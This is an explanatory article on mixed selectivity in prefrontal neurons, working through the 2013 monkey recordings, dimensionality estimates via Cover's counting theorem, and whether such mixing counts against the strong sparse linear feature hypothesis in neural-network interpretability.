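# Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons and the hypothesis that neural networks compute with sparse linear features

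## What mixed selectivity is and what the sparse linear view claims

The prefrontal cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer just behind the forehead. It contributes to attention, decision-making and working memory, and more broadly helps keep behaviour in line with a goal when the right action depends on the circumstances. Many of its neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning that each cell's activity depends on several things at once, such as which object an animal has just seen and which rule currently applies, and often on their particular combination.

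Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how artificial neural networks such as language models work, starts from some version of the sparse linear view. On this view, the activity inside a network at any moment is a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Each feature has a fixed direction and a meaning that a person could understand without looking at the others. The findings from the brain seem at first hard to reconcile with this view.

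### Three ways a neuron can respond

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An experimenter can place a fine electrode next to a neuron, count its spikes, and divide by the time to get a firing rate in spikes per second. This rate varies from trial to trial even when nothing in the experiment changes, so experimenters usually average it over many trials of the same condition. A task variable is anything that varies between trials and matters to the task, and a condition is one combination of values of all the task variables. A recording therefore produces, for each neuron, a list of average firing rates, one per condition.

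In the prefrontal cortex, information is present across the population but hard to see in any one neuron. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *Mixed selectivity* that about 30 to 40 per cent of prefrontal neurons respond to a cue that predicts a shock, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the amygdala, a deeper structure involved in emotional learning. But the prefrontal responses are modest changes from a high baseline of about 10 spikes per second.

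An example that Tye and colleagues take from mice makes the kinds of response concrete. Mice learn from one another what is safe to eat. A mouse smells a companion's breath, which carries the scent of either banana or strawberry, and later comes across one of the two fruits. It leans towards the fruit whose scent it met before. That makes two task variables (scent and fruit) and four conditions. Here are the average rates, in spikes per second, of three invented neurons:

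| Scent on breath | Fruit found | Fruit neuron (pure) | Sum neuron (linear mixed) | Conjunction neuron (nonlinear mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | banana | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| banana | strawberry | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| strawberry | banana | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| strawberry | strawberry | 15 | 20 | 17 |

The fruit neuron has pure selectivity, meaning its firing depends on only one task variable, the fruit. The sum neuron has linear mixed selectivity, meaning its rate is a weighted sum of its responses to several variables. Its rate starts from an average of 12 and moves up or down by 3 with the scent and by 5 with the fruit. We can check that the effect of the fruit doesn't depend on the scent by swapping the banana for a strawberry, which raises the rate by 10 with either scent.

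For the conjunction neuron, the same swap adds nothing after a banana scent and 12 spikes per second after a strawberry scent. No weighted sum can reproduce this pattern. The closest one starts from the neuron's average rate of 8 and adds or subtracts 3 for each variable, which predicts rates of 2, 8, 8 and 14 going down the table. The actual rates differ from these predictions by +3, −3, −3 and +3. These differences are the interaction term, the part of a response that remains after subtracting the separate effect of each variable. A neuron that has an interaction term shows nonlinear mixed selectivity.

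Tye and colleagues point out that the nonlinear relation between input current and firing rate in ordinary neurons would be enough to produce such a cell. For example, one input might signal strawberry scent and another strawberry fruit, with the neuron firing above its baseline only when their sum passes a threshold that neither input can reach alone.

With real, noisy data, researchers use regression to sort neurons into the three kinds. They predict a neuron's firing rate from the task variables, then add the product of those variables as another predictor and check whether the prediction improves. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* uses this method with two variables that describe a social gaze, its content and its state. It classifies a neuron as pure if only one variable matters and as nonlinear mixed if the product matters.

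These labels depend on which variables the experimenter chose. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if the experimenter treats these as two variables, but pure if the experimenter uses the single variable "praise". Interactions also depend on this choice. A neuron that fired at 15 whenever scent and fruit matched, and at 5 whenever they did not, would have only an interaction term in the table above. If the experimenter had listed "match" as a variable, the same neuron would be purely selective.

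Neuroscientists have not always welcomed the idea of mixed selectivity. Following David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in the visual cortex, many looked for cells that each had one job. In *Mixed selectivity*, one author recalls being accused at a major meeting of turning the cortex into "a bowl of porridge". Tye and colleagues now regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mainly near sensory inputs and motor outputs.

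### The smallest case, worked through

Why would a brain want neurons like the conjunction neuron? Two binary variables are enough to see the main reason. Let a be +1 when the breath smells of strawberry and −1 when it smells of banana, and let b be +1 or −1 in the same way for the fruit. The product ab is then +1 when the two match and −1 when they differ. Write r for the response of the whole population: a list with one number per neuron, each measured from that neuron's own average rate. Then

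r = w1·a + w2·b + w3·ab

where w1, w2 and w3 are also lists with one number per neuron. For the three neurons in the table, in the order of the columns, w1 = (0, 3, 3), w2 = (5, 5, 3) and w3 = (0, 0, 3). The formula involves no assumption about how neurons work. With two binary variables it fits any set of average responses exactly, and Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, prove the general version: any such representation splits in one way only into an average, parts that depend on single variables, and interactions. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, build their model neurons from the same terms for a task with coloured shapes, so that each neuron becomes a point in a space whose axes are colour, shape and the interaction of the two.

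Now suppose that some cell downstream has to fire when exactly one of the two, scent or fruit, is strawberry. This is the case in which the mouse should hold back, and logicians call the function exclusive or, XOR for short. Let the downstream cell be a linear readout: it multiplies each incoming rate by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Whatever weights it uses, its total has the form

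y = α·a + β·b + γ·ab

plus a constant that the threshold can absorb. Here α is the weighted sum of the entries of w1, and β and γ come from w2 and w3 in the same way.

Without the interaction term, γ is zero. In the two conditions where scent and fruit differ, the totals are α − β and β − α, and both must exceed θ. They add up to zero, so θ must be negative. In the two conditions where scent and fruit match, the totals are α + β and −α − β, and both must be at most θ. These also add up to zero, so θ must be zero or more. The two requirements contradict each other, so the readout fails for every choice of weights. Adding any number of fruit neurons and sum neurons would not change this.

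With the interaction term present, a readout can use weights that cancel a and b and leave only ab. For the neurons in the table, the weights −2 (fruit neuron), 5 (sum neuron) and −5 (conjunction neuron) do this. The totals for the four rows are −15, +15, +15 and −15, so a threshold of zero separates the middle two rows from the other two. In general, the cancellation works as long as w3 is not a combination of w1 and w2. The conjunction neuron alone would not be enough, because its rate is the same in three of the four conditions. It supplies the interaction term, and the readout uses the other two neurons to cancel the rest.

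When there are many binary variables, a linear readout of them cannot compute the vast majority of yes/no functions, so XOR is not a special case. With two variables, there are 16 ways to assign a yes or a no to the four conditions, and as *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes, a linear readout can produce all of them except XOR and its negation. The share it can produce shrinks dramatically as the number of variables grows.

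The argument also depends on the readout being linear. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* studied navigation in which the direction of the reward was the XOR of two cues. It points out that the brain has mechanisms that could support nonlinear decoding, and a nonlinear decoder could extract the XOR from purely selective cells. So the interaction term w3 adds no information about scent and fruit, but it allows the next cell to be simpler.

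### Dimensionality

The population's average response to each condition can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Without the interaction term, the four points are the corners of a flat parallelogram. The two "match" corners are at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the two "differ" corners are at the ends of the other. Because the diagonals cross, no flat cut can separate the two pairs. The interaction term pushes the pairs apart, out of the plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat cut can divide those corners into any two groups.

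Dimensionality is the number of independent axes needed to place the population's average responses to all conditions. It is two for the parallelogram and three for the tetrahedron. (Some counts are one higher because they include the overall average response as an axis.) Linear mixing does not change this number. Replacing some pure neurons with sum neurons may tilt or stretch the parallelogram but leaves it flat, which is why Tye and colleagues treat pure and linear mixed codes as equivalent for a linear readout.

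The gap between the two kinds of code widens quickly as variables are added. According to Trager and colleagues, if the variables contribute only separately, each adds its number of values minus one to the dimensionality. If every interaction is present, the dimensionality can reach the total number of conditions minus one. Ten binary variables therefore give 10 dimensions in the first case and up to 1,023 in the second. At that upper limit, a linear readout can learn any assignment of yes and no to the conditions, and a new task requires changing only the readout's weights, not the population itself.

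High dimensionality requires neurons that differ from one another as well as nonlinearity, because a thousand copies of the conjunction neuron add no more dimensions than one. The number of neurons needed for maximal dimensionality also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty binary variables make more than a million conditions, and a code of maximal dimensionality needs about as many neurons. Tye and colleagues conclude that a brain cannot combine every variable with every other and has to select which ones to combine for each task.

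The best-known parallelogram comes from artificial networks. In many language models, researchers take the list of numbers that stands for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and get a result close to "queen". The four words are the four conditions of two binary variables, sex and royalty. Trager and colleagues show that they form a parallelogram exactly when the interaction term is zero. This is the same term that gives a prefrontal readout its power.

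### Features, directions and superposition

Each layer of an artificial neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout in a picture. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare.

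Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a way to find order anyway. Their unit is the feature, loosely a property of the input, such as being in French or containing a curve. (They consider several definitions and commit firmly to none.) A representation is linear, in their sense, if each feature i has its own direction W_i in the space of activations, and the activations on a given input are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value x_i of its feature:

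activations = x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + …

A feature direction can align with a single neuron, but it usually involves many. "Linear" describes only the last step, from feature values to activations, which is a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues expect the features themselves to be nonlinear functions of the input in almost every case, since detecting a dog from pixels takes a lot of nonlinear computation.

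On this view, a polysemantic neuron can arise in two ways. The first is a rotation, which is harmless. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two features that each occupy one neuron and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the original arrangement. The second is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

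Shi and colleagues also give a simple example that puts two features into one dimension. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores only their difference, h = f1 − f2. A decoder that reads positive values of h as f1 and negative values as f2 makes a mistake only when both features are present, because h is then zero, just as it is when both are absent. If each feature independently appears in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one input in ten thousand, and the decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. If each independently appears in half of inputs, the decoder accounts for none of the variance. The decoder has to be nonlinear because the best linear one accounts for only 50 per cent of the variance, however rare the features are.

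The sparse linear view depends on features being sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are present on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them, even though they then interfered with one another.

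*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, which concerns how features are stored, from linear accessibility, which concerns how they are read back. The number of neurons required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once if decoding can be nonlinear, but nearly with the square of that number if decoding must be linear.

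The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so researchers estimate them, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions, often far more than the layer has neurons, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. A person then looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and tries to name what they share. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists some of the results, from a direction for words that begin with "w" in a small model to one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the bridge direction, the model's text shifted towards the bridge, which is decent evidence that the direction affects the model's output and isn't just a pattern people read into the data.

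### A weak claim and a strong one

How much we can conclude from such findings depends on the claim they are meant to support. The weak linear hypothesis holds that some features of a network, perhaps many, are directions in its activation space. Few people in the field dispute it. Lee and colleagues object that it is almost too safe, because finding a feature with some other shape would not refute it.

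They also describe a case in which, as with the praise neuron, a model looked tidy or untidy depending on which variables the experimenters chose. Researchers trained a model on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, and tried to read the board from its activations with linear readouts. The readouts were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when they classified pieces as black or white, and 99 per cent of the time when they classified them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

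The strong feature hypothesis is far more ambitious. The name comes from Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who doubts the hypothesis. His essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) divides it into two assumptions. The first is that all, or the vast majority, of the features a network uses are linear, meaning they are represented as directions. The second, which Smith calls monosemanticity, is that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both hold, a long enough list of features is a complete description of the network's computation.

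Either assumption could fail without the other. Smith's example is a variable that counts the rounds of some internal loop. A network might well give this variable its own direction, but nobody could interpret that direction without first understanding the procedure that uses it. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) divides the linear assumption further into two claims, that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that a network's state is a sparse sum of such features, and questions only the first.

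Recordings published in 2013 suggested that much of the usefulness of prefrontal neurons in monkeys comes from interaction terms, which are spread across cells that have no clear meaning individually. Is this evidence against the hypothesis that artificial networks decompose into sparse linear features that are each meaningful alone, or can both be true?

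## The 2013 prefrontal study and what it measured

The 2013 study used recordings that the neuroscientists Warden and Miller had made for *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (2010), in which they asked how a single brain area can both hold things in memory and adjust behaviour to the context. They had trained two monkeys to remember a sequence of two objects, varied what the monkeys had to do with the memory, and recorded individual neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the task. For the 2013 study, they and a group of theorists used the recordings to ask how many different decisions a simple downstream cell could learn to make from this activity.

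### The task and the neurons

Each trial began when the monkey grasped a bar and fixed its gaze on the centre of a screen. Two different objects then appeared one after the other, each followed by a short delay, and the monkey had to show that it remembered both objects and their order. In the recognition task, it saw another sequence and had to release the bar if this matched the first, or keep holding the bar until a matching sequence appeared. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once, including the two from the sequence, and had to look at those two in the order they had appeared. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials.

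The two tasks looked the same on the screen until the end of the second delay and differed only in what the monkey would have to do next. The task variables were the first object (one of four), the second object (one of the remaining three) and the task (recognition or recall), which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. During the first delay, before the second object appeared, there were only 4 × 2 = 8. The 2013 analysis covers 237 neurons from area 46, a part of the lateral prefrontal cortex.

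Earlier work had found hints of interactions in these experiments. Warden (2006), in *Multi-item Memory in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found that the activity of most neurons during the delay depended on both images, and that a neuron's responses to single images only partly predicted its response to a pair. Warden and Miller then found that neurons encoded the first object more strongly than the second during recall, and the reverse during recognition. This is an interaction in the sense of the mouse example, because how much the firing rate changes when one object is swapped for another depends on the task.

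Some neurons responded to peculiar combinations of object, order and task. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after C. It is hard to say what this second neuron represents.

### Decoding a variable from interactions alone

The usual test of whether a neuron is selective for the task compares its average firing rate over the 12 recall conditions with its average over the 12 recognition conditions. The researchers call a difference between these averages classical selectivity. They suspected that averaging discards information. A neuron might fire at 15 spikes per second for object A in recall and for object B in recognition, and at 5 for the other two combinations. It would average 10 in both tasks, so it would have no classical selectivity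 for the task. But anyone who knew which object the monkey saw could tell the task from the neuron's firing rate.

To measure how much information about the task the population held without classical selectivity, the researchers added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a decoder to identify the task from the whole population's activity on single trials, and tested it on trials not used for training.

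With the original data, the decoder's accuracy peaked close to 100 per cent for the task and for each of the two objects. After the researchers removed the classical selectivity, accuracy for the task began at chance and rose towards the original level as the trial went on. It also rose with the number of neurons. Decoding the first and second objects gave similar results, as did subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response instead of adding noise.

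Assuming that the decoder is a single linear readout, its accuracy starts at chance because there are only two conditions before the first object appears, recall and recognition, and equalising their averages leaves nothing to tell them apart. Accuracy can climb once there are more conditions. Equal averages in every neuron still give the readout's total the same average over the recall conditions as over the recognition conditions, so the readout can't put all of the recall conditions above its threshold and all of the recognition conditions below it. It can, however, get every condition but one right if that one lies far enough on the wrong side of the threshold to balance the others. The best possible score is therefore 7 of the 8 conditions in the first delay and 23 of the 24 in the second.

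The result shows that interactions alone carry a lot of information about each variable, which an experimenter who looks only at average effects will miss. It is weaker evidence about how the brain decodes the task, because the intact population also had average effects, and a downstream cell decoding only the task would do better to use them.

### Counting the decisions a readout can learn

The 2013 study mainly measured dimensionality, which is difficult to measure directly. Each point is an average over a limited number of trials, so it is always slightly off, and these errors push the points out of the flat surface they really lie on. Simply counting axes would therefore give close to the maximum dimensionality for almost any code.

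The researchers used the connection between dimensionality and linear readouts instead. Assign a yes or a no to each of the 24 conditions, in any way at all. There are 2^24 = 16,777,216 ways to do this, and each is a classification that a downstream cell might have to make. For a given classification, one can train a linear readout on some of the recorded trials and check on the remaining trials whether it gives the right answer for every condition. The researchers estimated how many of the 16.8 million classifications a readout could learn. If M is that number, their estimate of the dimensionality is

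d = log2 M

so that d is 24 if a readout can learn all of them. (This is one of the counts that include the overall average as an axis, which is why the maximum is 24 and not 23.)

Using many classifications also makes the estimate less sensitive to noise. Tang, Mattar and colleagues (2017), in *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations*, applied a version of the method to brain scans of people learning the values of twelve unfamiliar shapes. They point out that noise can easily change the result for any one dividing surface, while the average over many is stable. They therefore measured the readout's average performance over the possible classifications instead of counting the ones it can learn. Trying all the classifications of twelve shapes would have taken too much computation, so they worked mainly with four shapes at a time.

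During the second delay, the estimated dimensionality of the monkeys' neural activity reached the maximum, 24. For comparison, the researchers simulated purely selective neurons, each encoding one task variable with as much noise as the real ones. The simulated population had fewer than 8 dimensions. During the first delay, the estimate for the real neurons also reached the maximum, which was 8 because there were 8 conditions.

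A linear readout of these neurons could make any yes/no decision about the 24 conditions, including decisions unrelated to the monkeys' training. The researchers illustrated this by training a simulated neuron on the recorded activity to perform a made-up task.

### Why eight, and how much sixteen more dimensions buy

Without interactions, pure and linear mixed neurons can produce at most 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 dimensions. The overall average contributes one dimension and the task contributes another. Any of four objects can come first, which adds three dimensions (the number of values minus one). Any of the four can also come second, although only three are possible on any one trial, which adds three more. The other 16 dimensions can come only from interactions.

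To find out what those 16 dimensions are worth, we need to know how many classifications a linear readout can make of 24 points in 8 dimensions. The answer is in a theorem named after Thomas Cover, who set it out in a technical report for the US Air Force and credited several earlier authors with proofs. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a compact derivation. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which a linear readout with N adjustable weights, counting the threshold as one of them, can divide p points into a yes group and a no group. Now add one more point. For each division of the old points, there are two possibilities:

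- Some surface that produces the division also passes through the new point. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so the old division gives rise to two new ones.
- No such surface exists. The new point can then go on one side only, and the old division gives rise to one new one.

Requiring the surface to pass through a given point uses up one weight, so the first case applies to C(p, N − 1) of the old divisions. This gives

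C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and applying the rule repeatedly leads to

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of the numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, …, N − 1 items from p − 1 items].

In the mouse example, four conditions lay in a plane, so p = 4 and N = 3 (two dimensions plus the threshold). The formula correctly gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is all 16 classifications except XOR and its negation.

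For the monkeys' task without interactions, p = 24 and N = 8:

2 × (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 + 33,649 + 100,947 + 245,157) = 781,312

The figure of 781,312 is 4.7 per cent of the 16,777,216 classifications. For neurons without interactions, the true number must be lower, even if they had no noise. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which here means that no set of eight or fewer is linearly dependent. Without interactions, the conditions violate this assumption many times. Combining any two object sequences with both tasks gives four points that form a parallelogram, like the four conditions in the mouse example, and are therefore linearly dependent.

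The estimate of fewer than 8 dimensions for the simulated pure neurons has a different meaning, although the number looks the same. By the formula d = log2 M, it corresponds to fewer than 2^8 = 256 classifications. This counts the classifications a readout could learn reliably from a limited number of noisy trials, so it is much lower than the ceiling for noiseless points. The real neurons allowed at least 21 times as many classifications as any code without interactions could, and more than 65,000 times as many as the simulated neurons did.

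The theorem also shows that the estimate does not distinguish high dimensionalities very finely. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that a linear readout can typically handle about two random patterns per adjustable weight. Noiseless points in only 12 dimensions therefore already allow exactly half of the classifications of 24 conditions, which gives an estimate of 23 because d = log2 M. With 16 dimensions, the share is 95.3 per cent and the estimate is 23.9. An estimate of 24 is therefore exact if a readout can learn every classification, but if a few per cent of them failed unnoticed, the true number of dimensions might be well below 24. Noise has the opposite effect, since it makes each classification harder to learn. The true number hardly matters for a downstream cell, which could learn almost any classification in either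 case, but it matters more for anyone who wants to conclude that the prefrontal cortex uses every possible interaction.

The result for the first delay is weaker evidence than the result for the second. With 8 conditions, we can count exactly how many classifications a noiseless code without interactions allows. Each classification assigns each of the four objects a yes or no in recall and a yes or no in recognition. Switching the task changes the readout's total by the same amount for every object, so it can't turn a no into a yes for one object and a yes into a no for another. If switching to recall raises the total, no object can go from yes to no, which leaves three possible pairs of answers per object and 3^4 = 81 classifications. If it lowers the total, there are also 81. The 16 classifications that ignore the task appear in both groups, so the code allows 81 + 81 − 16 = 146 of the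 256 classifications. Interactions therefore increase the number of possible classifications less than twofold in the first delay, compared with at least 21-fold in the second.

### What the estimate depends on

The 237 neurons were recorded in different sessions, and the researchers combined them as if they had all been active on the same trials. This common practice produces a pseudo-population, which loses any fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial. Such fluctuations can be a serious problem for a readout because adding more neurons does not average them away. The researchers found that leaving these correlations out did not seem to affect decoding accuracy appreciably.

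To estimate what a population of more than 237 neurons could do, they also created new neurons by resampling the recorded ones. For example, a new neuron could respond to objects B, D, A and C the way a recorded neuron responded to A, B, C and D, respectively. Four objects can be rearranged in 24 ways, so 237 recorded neurons can produce up to 5,688 different ones, including the originals.

This procedure can't create interactions where there were none, because relabelling the objects for a neuron without interactions produces another neuron without interactions. It assumes that the brain treats the objects as interchangeable, so that for every neuron that prefers C after A, there are others that similarly prefer B after D. If the real neurons favoured some objects or combinations, the resampled population would be more varied than the real one. The researchers report that they checked for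 artificial dimensions and found none. Still, the results beyond 237 neurons describe a resampled population with the same statistics as the recorded one, not observed cells. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2013 study, later found more specialisation among the same neurons than random wiring would produce (*Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, 2014).

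The high dimensionality came from many neurons that each responded to a different and rather messy set of conditions. In principle, 24 neurons that each fired in only one of the 24 conditions, with a different condition for each neuron, would also have produced 24 dimensions, and a person could have labeled every neuron by its condition. (Neuroscientists call such cells grandmother cells, after a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.) The researchers ruled out this explanation by showing that the typical prefrontal neuron was active in many of the conditions and that the neurons with the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

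A more basic limit is the number of conditions. The estimate was 24, the highest value the experiment could have produced. With ten objects instead of four, there would be 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 conditions. The separate effects would then span 20 dimensions, and a complete set of interactions would bring the total to 180. The recordings don't show where between 20 and 180 the real neurons would fall. The monkeys also already knew both tasks well, and dimensionality may be different at other stages of training. Wójcik and colleagues found that prefrontal dimensionality fell while monkeys were learning a single task.

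As in the mouse example, the value of all these dimensions depends on whether the downstream cells are linear. Real neurons might do some nonlinear processing in their dendrites, the branches through which they receive input, and the researchers accept that this could be important. But they argue that not all of the important nonlinear steps take place inside single cells. If they did, the combinations would never have to appear in firing rates, and the recorded activity could have been low-dimensional, which it was not.

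### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

None of this shows that the monkeys used the interactions. The researchers' main evidence that they did comes from trials on which the monkeys made mistakes. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the researchers could use only the recall task for this analysis, which left 12 conditions and 121 neurons with enough error trials.

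On correct trials, the dimensionality during the second delay was close to its maximum of 12. On error trials, it was significantly lower, even though the monkey had not yet answered. The researchers checked several simpler explanations. The numbers of correct and error trials compared differed by less than 4 per cent, and changes in average firing rates or in the variability of single neurons could not account for the drop.

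The monkeys' errors also weren't due to failing to notice or remember the objects. The researchers trained decoders on correct trials to identify the first and second objects. These decoders were as accurate on error trials as on correct trials held out from training. The separate effects of the two objects on neural activity apparently kept their usual form when the monkey was about to get the answer wrong.

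This suggests that the interactions had weakened, and the researchers tested that directly. After subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response, they found that dimensionality was still significantly lower in error trials than in correct ones. The difference became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead. They concluded that the drop came specifically from the nonlinear part.

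The first of these two tests is more informative because it could have turned out otherwise. It shows that the interactions themselves were less consistent before errors. In the second test, little could differ between correct and error trials, because removing the nonlinear part leaves at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 dimensions in either case, and the decoders had already shown that the objects' separate effects were as strong on error trials as on correct ones.

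The researchers propose that the monkeys made errors because the interactions were unreliable, which left downstream cells unable to produce the correct response. But they observed the neurons without altering them, so the evidence is correlational. Distraction or a lapse in motivation might have disturbed the interactions and separately caused the wrong eye movement.

This alternative is more plausible because the researchers themselves show theoretically that neurons with strong nonlinear mixed selectivity are more sensitive than pure neurons to influences unrelated to the task. For example, a neuron that fires only when two inputs together pass a threshold may fall silent if a third, unrelated input drops slightly. The response of a neuron that merely adds up its inputs would shift a little but keep its pattern. If so, interactions would weaken first whenever the brain is in an unusual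 state, whether or not the decision depends on them. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to disrupt the interactions while leaving the separate effects alone, and see whether the errors follow.

A later experiment on another memory task did not find the same pattern. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded 404 neurons in area 46 and the neighbouring area 8a of two monkeys. Each monkey saw a white square on a screen and, three seconds later, a second one. It had to keep its eyes still if the two were in the same place and look at the second square if they were not. They counted a neuron as nonlinear if its preference for certain places changed between the first square and the second. Only 35 of the 404 neurons (8.7 per cent) met this criterion, and the changes were about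 as strong on error trials as on correct ones.

This is not a straightforward failure to replicate, for three reasons. First, Dang and colleagues measured the strength of the interaction in each neuron rather than the dimensionality of the population, and many interactions too weak to stand out in single neurons can together produce high dimensionality. Second, their comparison included neurons with as few as four correct and four error trials at each of three locations, which makes small differences hard to detect. Third, their task may have required fewer combinations, since the monkeys had to remember one place rather than two objects in order. Even so, the drop in dimensionality before errors was observed in one task and 121 neurons, and the one later study described here that looked for a similar effect did not find it.

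## The argument that prefrontal mixing counts against sparse linear features

It takes an argument with several steps to get from monkeys remembering pairs of objects to the inside of a language model. None of the authors discussed below sets out the whole of it, but neuroscientists and people who study artificial networks have supplied many of the pieces. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

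1. Flexible behaviour requires simple downstream cells to respond to many different combinations of task variables.
2. Such cells can do this only if the population they read has strong and diverse interaction terms.
3. A population with strong and diverse interaction terms has no short list of parts that each mean something alone.
4. Artificial networks that behave flexibly face similar demands, and their units are simple in the same way.
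5. So we should not expect artificial networks to decompose into a short list of features that each mean something alone.

If the argument works, it counts against the strong feature hypothesis but not the weak linear hypothesis. A network could have thousands of meaningful directions, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and still do much of its computation in ways that no list of those directions describes.

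### Why flexible behaviour needs mixing

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) begin *Why neurons mix* by arguing that prefrontal cells must take part in more than one task. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell served only one task, two or three tasks would use up the available cells.

That alone doesn't require interaction terms, since a cell could serve several tasks by adding up its inputs. The case for interactions depends on what the next cell can do with the activity. Fusi and colleagues note that the retina contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but only a complicated circuit, such as the rest of the visual system, can extract it. They therefore ask what a simple circuit could extract, and choose the linear readout as a conservative standard because a single cell can implement it. For a linear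 readout, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the activity, and high dimensionality requires diverse interaction terms.

One might worry that neurons with so many jobs would confuse the cells that read them. Miller and Fusi (2013) reply that adding mixed neurons has the opposite effect, because it exponentially increases the number of input-output mappings a readout can implement. (This growth has to stop once the readout can make every classification of the conditions.)

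Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, modeled how a network could hold a rule in memory. In their model, each rule is an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network's own connections keep stable. They found that when the right response depends on context, the neurons must have mixed selectivity, responding to combinations of sensory stimuli and the current mental state.

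For example, suppose there are two rules, and a tone means that the rule has changed. Consider a neuron that is active under rule 1 and silent under rule 2. It has to keep its state if no tone sounds and switch if one does. So it must fire after "rule 1, no tone" and after "rule 2, tone", but not after the other two combinations. This is XOR again, and the neuron is a linear readout of the cells that feed it. If each of those cells responds only to the rule or only to the tone, no set of connection strengths can produce this response. The network needs additional neurons that respond to combinations of rule and tone.

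Rigotti and colleagues also found that random connections are an easy way to get such neurons. Each additional neuron receives inputs of random strength from the network and from the sensory cells. Because it fires only above a threshold, it responds to particular combinations of inputs, and these combinations differ from neuron to neuron. On average, a task needs only about three times as many neurons when they are connected at random as when the network is designed specifically for that task.

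In their model, the number of neurons needed grows only linearly with the number of events and mental states in the task, as long as each neuron is active for a good share of the events. The number of neurons can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, because k binary variables can combine into 2^k mental states.

### Mixing as protection against noise

Prefrontal neurons might also mix variables for the sake of reliability, which has little to do with flexibility. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) argues that mixing lets the brain transmit information reliably even though its neurons are unreliable.

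They compare codes by the number of features that each neuron combines. A stimulus has K features, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron fires only for one combination of values of O features, and every such combination has its own neuron. Order 1 is pure selectivity. For the mouse's scent and fruit, the order-1 code has four neurons, one for each scent and one for each fruit, and two of them fire in any condition. The order-2 code also has four neurons, but each represents one condition, so only one fires at a time.

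A decoder makes mistakes when noise pushes the activity for one condition more than halfway towards the activity for another. What matters most is therefore the distance between the two conditions that are hardest to tell apart. Johnston and colleagues derive a simple formula for it:

squared distance ÷ energy = 2 × O/K

Here energy is the sum of the squared firing rates. At a fixed energy, the squared distance is proportional to the number of features that each neuron combines. For example, when a strawberry replaces the banana in the order-1 code, one fruit neuron stops firing and the other starts, while the scent neuron fires as before. The scent neuron's spikes use energy but don't help to tell the two fruits apart. In the order-2 code, all of the activity changes, so the squared distance is twice as large for the same energy.

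The error rate falls steeply as the distance grows. For three features with five values each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, their approximation gives about one error in 700 for the pure code and one in 80 million for the fully mixed code.

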